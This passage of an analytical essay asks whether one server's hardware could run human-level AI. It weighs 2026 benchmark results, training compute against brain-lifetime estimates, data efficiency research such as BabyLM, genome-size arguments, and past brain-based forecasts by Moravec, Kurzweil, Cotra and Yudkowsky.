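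It is weaker evidence about learning in general, and the foundation has warned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. The software company MindStudio explains that OpenAI also ran the test with an adapter that carried the model's reasoning from one step to the next, which the older models in its comparison didn't have. The adapter makes the improvement over those models look larger than it was, but using it is reasonable when comparing a model with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI also hasn't published Astra's size, which matters more for the hardware argument.

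#### Physical tasks

Intellectual work doesn't require hands, but engineers and surgeons also have to reason about physical objects, which AI models used to do badly. Two tests measure this reasoning without requiring a machine to handle anything. Epoch AI's test used 60 photos of people assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. The other test, ERQA, covers situations a robot might face. Qwen3.8 27B scored 65.5 percent on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.8 percent.

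#### Learning that lasts

An adult gets much better at a new job over a year, but the parameters of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B don't change while the models are in use. Any new information has to stay in their input, so Moonshot AI tells developers to send back the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning, with every request. Kimi K3 can process about a million tokens at once, which is roughly 42 hours of speech at two tokens per word and 200 words a minute.

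Summaries can help a model work with more material than its context window holds. In the web-search test, Moonshot AI had Kimi K3's history summarized whenever it reached 300,000 tokens. The model scored 91.2 percent, slightly better than the 90.4 percent it scored with the full million tokens and no summaries. So summaries can replace a complete record when the task is to find one fact. Becoming a good lawyer is different, because much of what a lawyer learns is judgement that is hard to write down. Owners of an open-weight model can also train it further on their own material, but that takes more memory than running it.

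None of the 45 tests in Moonshot AI's comparison measures whether a model gets better at a job over weeks or months. This is probably the largest weakness in the argument that one of these machines is already close to human-level intelligence. The definition requires this ability, and the models' design is a specific reason to expect them to do poorly at it.

### One machine or ten thousand agents

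Some of the most impressive AI results of 2026 provide very little evidence about what a single machine can do. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents, each a copy of a model working on a task by itself, found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years for one agent.

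A single server might need less than a hundred years, because it can run many copies of the model at once. If it could run 100 of these agents at full speed, it would take about a year. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model fits on one server, or how many copies would run there. It is also unclear whether the agents' work can be spread over a year in this way. If most of the 10,000 agents explored dead ends, a smaller group might have finished early by luck, or never tried the idea that worked.

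Running several copies of a model also makes ordinary test scores harder to interpret. On ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual puzzles, Moonshot AI ran each question five times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Kimi K3 scored 23 percent this way without tools. A person who gave five different answers to an exam question would not normally get the mark for the best one. In real work, five attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify the right one. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but a person has to judge a legal opinion or a building design.

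At 31 tokens a second, Kimi K3.1 Pro writes about 15 words a second, roughly eight times as fast as a fast typist. But most of those words may be reasoning that the user doesn't need, so the time to finish a task is a fairer measure, though it is seldom published. OpenAI reports it for two of its closed models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of longer computer tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 percent of the tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Kimi K3 scored 58.3 percent on the same test. Comparing the models' speed with people's would require knowing how long a competent office worker takes on these tasks.

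Scores achieved with tools may not reflect what one machine can do alone. Kimi K3 scores 43.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam by itself and 56 percent with tools. If a tool searches the web, some of the knowledge behind the second score sits in other companies' data centres. People use the web too, so banning it would be an odd way to test usefulness. For the hardware question, a sensible compromise is to disconnect the server from the internet and give it a reference library on its own disks. The text of English Wikipedia compresses to about 25 gigabytes, which is very little for a machine with six terabytes of RAM. Calculators and programming tools can also run locally, and they raise scores considerably. Qwen3.8 27B solved 65.7 percent of BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, by itself and 85.6 percent when it could also run code.

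### Why success would prove more than failure

If a six-terabyte server with no network connection could do a skilled adult's intellectual work across many professions and learn new tasks on the job, it would show that existing hardware is enough to run a human-level program, though not that the same server could have trained it. This conclusion would not require estimates of how many bits a synapse holds or how many operations a dendrite performs.

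A model that succeeds on only part of the range likewise proves that its hardware is enough for that part. Qwen3.8 27B runs on existing gaming cards and answers PhD-level science questions more accurately than people who have a PhD or are close to one. Before language models could do this, someone might reasonably have argued from the number of synapses in a scientist's brain that it would take a far larger machine.

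A model's failure at a task shows only that a particular program, trained in a particular way, isn't good enough. Anyone who judged Apple's best-equipped MacBook Pro by what it could do in 2024, for example, would have badly underestimated it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would run on that laptop. Between May 2024 and May 2026, its memory stayed at 128 gigabytes and its memory bandwidth rose by about half, while the best model's score on a fixed version of Artificial Analysis' index rose from 10 (Llama 3 70B) to 47 (DeepSeek V4 Flash). Those scores are for the uncompressed models, and the laptop versions do a little worse. The article describes the rise as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10.

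A pattern of failures can help show whether memory is the limit. If large models succeed at a task and small ones built with the same methods keep failing, lack of memory is a likely cause. Recall of rare facts seems to be an example. If the largest models fail too, a single server's limited memory is a less convincing explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra run in data centres with far more hardware than a single server, and neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This is modest evidence that something other than hardware is missing, although both models may still be too small.

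## What it takes to produce the software

Qwen3.8 27B runs on one gaming card, but producing it took far more computation than one such card could supply. Making a human-level program could also take far more computation than running it. So even if a single server could run such a program and only the software seemed to be missing, there might not be enough hardware to produce it.

### A lifetime's learning in FLOP

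The simplest estimate of what a brain spends on learning is its speed multiplied by its age. Carlsmith's central guess for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, and a 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

This estimate counts everything the brain does, including sleeping and regulating digestion, because nobody knows how to separate out the learning. It also depends on the brain's speed, which is uncertain. Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP for a lifetime.

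Training computation is easier to estimate for an AI model whose developer publishes the details. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.8e25 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. For closed models, Epoch AI estimates the computation from the developer's hardware or from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

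The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It took about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes at Carlsmith's central guess. The most capable models of late 2026 may have taken more, but their developers haven't published figures. If the computation for frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would now be around 4e27 FLOP. A bigger run doesn't guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller.

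| What the computation pays for | FLOP | One server with eight Blackwell chips (1e16 FLOP/s) | One Vera Rubin rack (1.3e18 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifetime at Byrnes's 1e14 FLOP/s | 1e23 | 4 months | 21 hours |
| A lifetime at Carlsmith's central guess | 1e24 | 3 years | 9 days |
| Training GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 67 years | 6 months |
| A lifetime at the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 1e26 | 320 years | 2.4 years |
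| Training Grok 4 | 5e26 | 1,600 years | 12 years |

These times assume peak speeds, and the rack's figure is for 8-bit arithmetic. Even so, the second row supports the view that existing hardware is enough. If somebody knew how to learn as efficiently as a brain does, one server could get through a human education in a few years. With the methods developers actually use, shown in the last row, the same server would take roughly 1,500 to 1,600 years.

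The final training run also accounts for only part of the computation needed to produce the software. AI companies use a lot of computation on experiments to find which training recipes work, and Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on why they do this before committing to a long and expensive run. The lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP includes nothing comparable, since a child doesn't have to invent the brain's learning method before using it.

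### How many words it takes

The gap in data is much wider than the gap in computation. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* estimates that a typical working-class American child hears about 6.5 million words a year. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, use a higher figure of about 50 million words by the age of five. Continued to the age of 20, these rates give about 130 million and 200 million words. Reading for an hour a day from the age of ten adds about 50 million more. A young adult has therefore heard and read roughly 250 million words, or 500 million tokens at two tokens per word. Llama 3.1's training data was about 31,000 times as large.

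People also see, touch and do things, and their senses take in about a billion bits per second. By that measure, a language model gets much less data than a person. But vision can't be a simple substitute for trillions of words, because blind people learn to speak and do intellectual work of every kind with far less sensory input than sighted people.

Training Llama 3.1 took about 38 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, but covered 31,000 times as many words. The brain therefore does several hundred times more computation per word. Much of that computation has nothing to do with language, but brains may need little data partly because they do so much computation on each piece of it.

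A Stanford study, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), found that AI models can make the same trade. The team tested how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computation. Simply repeating the text or enlarging the model eventually worsened performance, because the model started memorising. The team fixed this by applying weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that this recipe needed 5.17 times less data than the standard one, by extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. They also distilled eight models into one the size of a single original, which kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging.

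In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion. If that tenfold reduction in data carried over to the largest models, which nobody has shown, the data gap between Llama 3.1 and a person would still be about 3,000-fold. The method also requires extra computation, which a single machine doesn't have.

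#### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have competed to train the best language model on a human-sized amount of text. The main English track, Strict, allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. Since 2025, the challenge has also capped the total number of words a model is trained on, counting repeats, at ten times its allowance (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). This is still generous, because children mostly hear each sentence once.

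The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. The best scores Bazin and colleagues found were 86 percent after training on 100 million words, from a model called GPT-BERT, and 81 percent after 10 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and a majority vote among them scores 96.

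That sounds nearly human, but the models do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most telling. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent on a test of these constructions, and even training on 50 million words hardly raised its performance at forming questions above chance. Children manage simple questions by the age of two, after roughly 10 million words, according to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*. Training models on speech to children rather than Wikipedia made no consistent difference, which suggests to Bazin and colleagues that the models learn differently from infants.

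Progress has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 2025 Strict track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. Some of this may be due to the new limit on repetition. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score in the 2026 multilingual track was 80.75 percent in May of that year. World knowledge is weaker still. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) came out, it had the highest score in the 2026 Strict track, 59.5 percent on a test where guessing gets 50.

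Some BabyLM entries match a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, even though Meta trained its large models on trillions of words. So the kind of grammar BLiMP tests doesn't need much data, and we can learn little from BLiMP scores about what the extra trillions of words add. According to a footnote in Charpentier and colleagues' report, the circuits that let a model pick up a new task from examples in its input seem to appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least five times what a person has heard and read by age 20. For human-level ability, being unable to learn tasks this way is a worse failing than bad grammar.

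Wilcox et al. (2025), who organise the challenge, read its first round more favourably. They think it showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in ways that plausibly resemble a child's. But the competitors are mostly small academic teams with little computing power, and no entry came close to the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime. So the results can't rule out a method that learns from 100 million words by using enormously more computation on each one.

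### What evolution contributed

One objection to comparing a model's training with a human lifetime is that a model starts from random parameters, while a baby starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that what AI researchers call learning corresponds more closely to evolution and lifetime learning combined than to lifetime learning alone. Most animals are born able to do much of what they need. A newborn foal stands and walks within hours, and a spider doesn't learn to build a web by trial and error. On this view, evolution did most of the computation, and 1e24 FLOP covers only what a childhood adds. The whole process could take vastly more. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed about 1e41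 FLOP.

The reply is that evolution could not have passed on much knowledge, because the genome is too small to hold it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits, so the whole genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Six terabytes is nearly 8,000 times as much. Even if the whole genome described synapses, it would have only one bit for every 16,000 of them. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) concludes that the brain's design must be simple enough to fit in "our (rather small) genome", and that the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random.

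The useful part of the genome is probably much smaller than 775 megabytes. Only one or two percent of the genome codes for proteins. The geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated in 1961 that natural selection could have accumulated only about 100 million bits of information, or 12.5 megabytes, in the ancestors of complex animals since the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago. Later work suggests that sexual reproduction allows a faster rate, so the total could be higher. The genetic difference between people and chimpanzees is also modest. In 2005, a consortium that sequenced the chimpanzee genome counted about 35 million single-letter differences from ours. Listing them would take perhaps 40 megabytes, and most of them probably have no effect.

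The genome argument is right on its main point. An adult's knowledge of law or chemistry can't be in the genes, and the brain must have some way of acquiring it that takes at most a few hundred megabytes to specify. Newborns could still know useful things, because a few megabytes is plenty for instincts, a rough wiring plan, and rules about what to pay attention to and when. Foals, for example, also have small genomes and can walk soon after birth.

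Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, from scratch. Byrnes takes this as evidence that brains don't learn by imitation the way language models do. A follower of the linguist Noam Chomsky would take the same case as evidence that children are born with some of the grammar.

The small size of the genome also can't show how hard it is to match the brain's ability to learn from little data. Language models already have compact learning methods. Karpathy's nanoGPT, which trains a small GPT-2 model, has about 600 lines of code, not counting the software libraries it relies on. It is thousands of times smaller than the genome, but it lacks the brain's ability to learn from little data.

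The search argument also has a weak point, which is that evolution is a very inefficient search. It involves no reasoning about why a design failed, and almost nothing about an animal's life affects the search except how many offspring it left. Training Grok 4 took about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's figure for evolution, and the resulting model outperforms most people on many tests. That is strong evidence that producing the software doesn't require the full 1e41. However, language models, unlike evolution, started with trillions of words written by people whose brains had already evolved, so their training drew on results of evolution's search without having to repeat it.

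The two arguments are therefore compatible, because evolution may have run an enormous search for a program that turned out to be short. The difficulty of writing that program depends on how much of the search human insight can skip, which can't be inferred from the genome's size or the amount of computation evolution used.

### How much room is left

An estimate from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, tries to put a number on how far software could still improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, suggest about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion-fold, in training efficiency. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions. They build it in two steps:

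- **Catching up with the brain: 5 orders.** A lifetime's learning takes 1e24 FLOP, and they assume that GPT-6 would take 1e29.
- **Going beyond the brain: 4 to 12 orders.** People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and evolution had to work with biological materials.

The total is 9 to 17 orders, and 13 is the midpoint.

Davidson and colleagues got the 1e29 in the first step by assuming that GPT-6 would be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, not by estimating a real model's training computation. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra but hasn't published its training computation. If training computation grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5e26, no developer would reach 1e29 until late 2028. Starting from Grok 4 instead shrinks the first step from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7. Across Carlsmith's range for the brain, that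 step could be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.7.

This step also treats one finished brain and one finished model as equally valuable. A frontier model stores more information about law, chemistry and Portuguese than any single person does, but it may be worse at learning a job. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-6's computations might be more or less useful than a brain's.

The second step is weaker, though it contributes most of the total. It rests on work by Davidson that was still unpublished at the time. The arguments given are good reason to think that brains aren't optimal, since it would be a strange coincidence if they were, but they don't show whether the available improvement is tenfold or a trillion-fold. The estimated range spans eight orders of magnitude, so its midpoint isn't much of a best guess.

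Cutting a training run of 1e29 FLOP by 13 orders of magnitude would leave 1e16 FLOP, which a server with eight Blackwell chips can do in one second. Cutting it by 17 orders would leave 1e12 FLOP. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters can store about 3.2 trillion bits of knowledge, so at the top of the range a program would have to learn that much with less than one operation per bit. Davidson and colleagues could answer that some savings appear only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and so wouldn't shrink a run to one second. But in that case, a saving of 13 orders at the scale of a data centre is little evidence of what one server could train.

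Even so, if brains do learn from 1e24 FLOP or less, training software can probably improve by a few more orders of magnitude, because a working example exists. This more modest claim is about what physics allows. Davidson and colleagues explicitly set aside whether people can achieve that improvement.

### A compact method that nobody has found

Byrnes thinks people can produce the software, and that the last part of the work will be quick. He expects that language models will never reach human-level intelligence and that a different, brain-like kind of AI will replace them. He guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, the same stage takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also expects that one gaming graphics card will be enough to train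 such a program from scratch, with about a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022.

The 30 person-years start only once the method clearly works, and he thinks most of the labour comes before that point. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. Getting from nothing to the level of a good human player was hard, but going from there to far beyond any human took little extra work.

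By Byrnes's figures, training at the speed he expects would take more than one card. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took 2.1e25 FLOP. A thousandth of that, 2.1e22, would take the gaming card eight years. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks because developers will spread it over many chips, which here means about 200 cards. A small company could still afford that, so his main point holds if his estimate of the computation is right. But he bases that estimate largely on his own opinions about how the brain computes.

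The most common objection is that if a far better method existed, somebody would have found it, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare. But he points to simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases, and to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026. This supports his view that an answer can exist for a long time without anyone finding it, but it weakens his claim that language models will be no more than a handy research tool in the search for the new method.

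I think many engineers would say a better objection is that first versions of a technology work badly. Paul Christiano has long argued that technologies usually improve gradually, and that a poor version of a new kind of AI would come years before a great one. Byrnes replies that something specific would have to hold the method back during those years, and he can't see what it would be. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models needed a long series of improvements only because they depend so heavily on data and computation. He may be right, but nobody has a brain-like program to test this on. Researchers have had dozens of theories about what the cortex's layers do, and Byrnes admits that the simulations built on them are toys.

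His evidence that language models lack something essential has also become weaker. He wrote that existing AI was nowhere near able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help. Hardly any skilled adults can do that either, so this is a much higher standard than human-level intelligence. His underlying complaint was that the models can't figure out new things for themselves. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, is hard to reconcile with the strong form of that claim. But no model has yet been shown to keep getting better at a job for months, as he says a brain-like learner would.

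### Whether AI is speeding up the search

If people can't find better software quickly, AI systems might. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from November, measured how often the company's agents finish tasks on their own:

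| Task | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March) | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the improvement may also come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, according to the report, as cited in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

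OpenAI is using its agents more. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by October, each researcher's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work a day, up from half a workday in May. When 101 research staff were surveyed on what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the typical answer was 40 percent of their team's people, or 30 percent of its computing power. These answers may be unreliable, because people are often bad at guessing how much a tool speeds them up.

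The effect on the models themselves looks much smaller. According to iXBT, OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the field since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two rates cover different models and periods, but taken at face value, OpenAI's is 17 percent higher, while the agents' working time rose elevenfold in five months. Better models may still be in development, since research changes take months to reach a finished product.

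Automating a lot of research work can still produce only a small speed-up. If agents could do 46 percent of the work instantly and the other 54 percent took as long as before, research would go less than twice as fast. In its September report, OpenAI expects this sort of bottleneck, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' time, and names computing power as another limit.

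Choosing what to try seems to be one of those hard tasks. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of their ideas. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas.

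METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says that agents do better than people on AI research tasks when the budget is small and worse when it is large, because people keep making progress with more time and money while agents level off. Its examples are tests from 2024 and 2025, so the budget at which people overtake agents has probably changed since. A search for an unknown learning method is about as large and open-ended as a research task gets, so it is the kind of task where agents currently have the least advantage.

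How much AI can help also depends on how much computation it takes to test an idea. A computer can check a finished mathematical proof with little computation, but the only known way to find out whether a learning method reaches human level is to train a system with it. If Byrnes is right that 2e22 FLOP is enough, a single Rubin rack could run such a test in under five hours, and a data centre full of agents could try thousands of candidates a week. If each test takes as much computation as training Grok 4, the same rack would need 12 years to run one.

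## How forecasts based on the brain have turned out

People have used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast progress in AI since the 1980s, so some of the predicted dates have passed. Most of these forecasts predict both when computers will be as powerful as a brain and when they will be able to do what a person does. The hardware predictions are much easier to check.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

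In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the brain performs 1e14 calculations per second. He multiplied his estimate for the retina, a billion calculations per second, by 100,000 because he took the brain to be that many times as large. He estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, assuming one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. He then extended a graph of how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900, and concluded that by the 2020s $1,000 would buy computing power equal to the brain's.

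The scaling step is weak. Moravec's essay gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of size would have given a factor of 1,000. But he thought computer performance was doubling every year, and at that rate a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. A forecaster can therefore get the hardware date about right from a poor estimate of the brain.

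Moravec's prediction for speed came true. The graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC does 83 trillion operations per second, and it went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, which is less than $1,000 in 1998 money. His prediction for memory was far off, because the card has only 24 gigabytes, about a four-thousandth of what he thought a mind needs. He expected memory and speed to keep growing together, as they had since the first electronic computers, so that a machine could always run through its whole memory in about a second. In graphics chips, however, speed has grown much faster than memory.

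The 1998 essay gives a date only for hardware, but Moravec argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better computers. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had expected human-level AI around 2010, on supercomputers doing 1e13 operations per second. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec's explanation by 1998 was that nobody would dedicate a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to one person's job. The cost of speed no longer explains the gap, since cheap machines have been fast enough by his measure since 2022. The best model that runs on one answers science questions better than most PhDs, but it can't do a skilled adult's whole job.

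Moravec also foresaw that factories would train programs on big computers and copy the results into cheaper ones. He suggested that the big computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the cheaper ones. A data centre would need about 700,000 times the speed of the gaming card to finish Grok 4's training run in 100 days.

Ray Kurzweil made a higher estimate in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* (2023), he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2e16 calculations per second, and said this might be too high. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by 2019. A graphics card at about that price in 2019 did roughly 1.3e13 operations per second, about 1/1,500 of what he predicted.

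Kurzweil's prediction about ability has held up better. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it could not tell it from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The judges took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's own bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass, and even passing those would not show that a machine can do a person's work.

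Kurzweil was less successful at predicting how it would happen. In an essay from the early 2000s on the website Edge, he agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient and said the brain would show people how to write the software. He thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all its several hundred regions within thirty years. Neuroscientists are still far from that, and the program that fooled the judges had learned from text. Kurzweil also said that copying the brain was not the only route, and he worked with neural networks himself. Still, he was badly wrong about the hardware and mostly wrong about the method, so his good prediction of the date is weak evidence that his reasoning was sound.

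### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, added the step that Moravec had treated lightly, the cost of training. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, says that she wanted to date "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method was roughly this:

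1. Estimate how much computation a brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network of that size with the methods of 2020.
3. Work out when someone could afford it, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods.

*Moore's Law*, a page that retells the debate, gives her estimates as about 1e16 FLOP/s for running the program and 1e33 FLOP for training it. The training figure is a billion times the computation a brain does in a lifetime of learning, by Carlsmith's central guess. She took a weighted average of several "anchors" to get it, ranging from one human lifetime to the whole of evolution. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

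In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's inputs with data from Epoch AI. She had expected effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on budgets and chip prices. Her large error was in the efficiency of methods, which she expected to improve 1.3-fold a year, against Epoch AI's estimate of threefold. She had relied mainly on OpenAI's study of image recognition, then lowered the rate it found because she thought narrow tasks with clear benchmarks probably improve faster than general ability. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

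A simplified calculation shows how much it matters. GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP in 2020, so 1e33 was ten orders of magnitude away. If growth had stayed constant from then on, effective compute would reach 1e33 in these years:

| Inputs | Growth per year | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 2038 |
| Corrected for the amount of computation only | 4.7-fold | 2035 |
| Corrected for better methods only | 8.3-fold | 2031 |
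| Corrected for both | 10.7-fold | 2030 |

Cotra's own date was later than the one in the first row because she expected growth to slow and allowed for larger requirements. The threefold rate is disputed, but using Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1-fold rate instead moves the date in the last row only to 2031.

Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, made similar corrections to a successor model by Tom Davidson, which had put full automation of the economy around 2040. Using Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox then assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5 percent of AI research, which cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. Together the changes moved the date to late 2028, so much of the shift depends on the 2.5 percent assumption, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. His three scenarios ran from 2026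 to 2035, and he gives a mean of 2030.

Nobody knows yet how far off Cotra's date was. Alexander calls it about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, several of which extend the same trends. Her inputs can now be checked, and some were clearly too low, but the 1e33 figure can't be checked because nobody has trained transformative AI, as she defines it, and measured the computation used.

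### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound. In a 2021 dialogue with an imaginary Moravec, he argued that the date of human-level AI depends on computing power over time, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation a mind takes at each level of knowledge. People can graph only the first, he said, and even a good graph doesn't give a date, because almost nothing is known about the last. He also pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI must use 20 watts and will arrive when computers become that efficient.

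Better software has greatly reduced the computing power needed to play strong chess. Moravec had compared his estimate of the brain's computing power with that of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about one-thirtieth of the power he estimated for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But in 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level. It searched about 20,000 positions a second, where Deep Blue had searched 200 million. The 1997 match showed how much computing power chess took with the software of the time, so it was little evidence of how much of his brain Kasparov used.

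In his reassessment, Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. Yudkowsky had expected AI before 2050 either because existing methods would succeed early or because people would find new ones, and so far the first has happened. Alexander sees no shift large enough to make Cotra's measurements useless. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees, and points to models that reason at length before answering. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier versions had each taken roughly 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so its effect is small compared with the many orders of magnitude gained in training.

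The same critic objects to averaging the anchors. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a mind. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This supports the result but doesn't justify including the worms.

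Another dispute is about whether Cotra's model was adjusted to give a respectable-sounding date. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that if Cotra had got the rate of software progress right, social pressure would have led her to adjust something else. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of that rate existed, so she had little freedom. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she changed about five other things. Those changes show that the model could give different answers, but not that anyone adjusted it dishonestly.

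### How small could the machine be?

Some people estimate how much hardware a mind needs without forecasting a date. Yudkowsky's estimates are about the lowest. He has claimed that a superintelligence could fit human-level thinking onto a 286. He has also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though he guessed that getting fairly close might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes could find no written justification for either hardware claim.

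The objection about live video is strong against the 286 but weaker against the 1995 computer. A typical processor that year, Intel's 90-megahertz Pentium, did roughly 150 million instructions per second. Moravec estimates that 100 million is enough to follow a road, while a coarse three-dimensional sense of a room takes a billion. A mind on the 1995 computer would see badly, but blind people do every kind of intellectual work.

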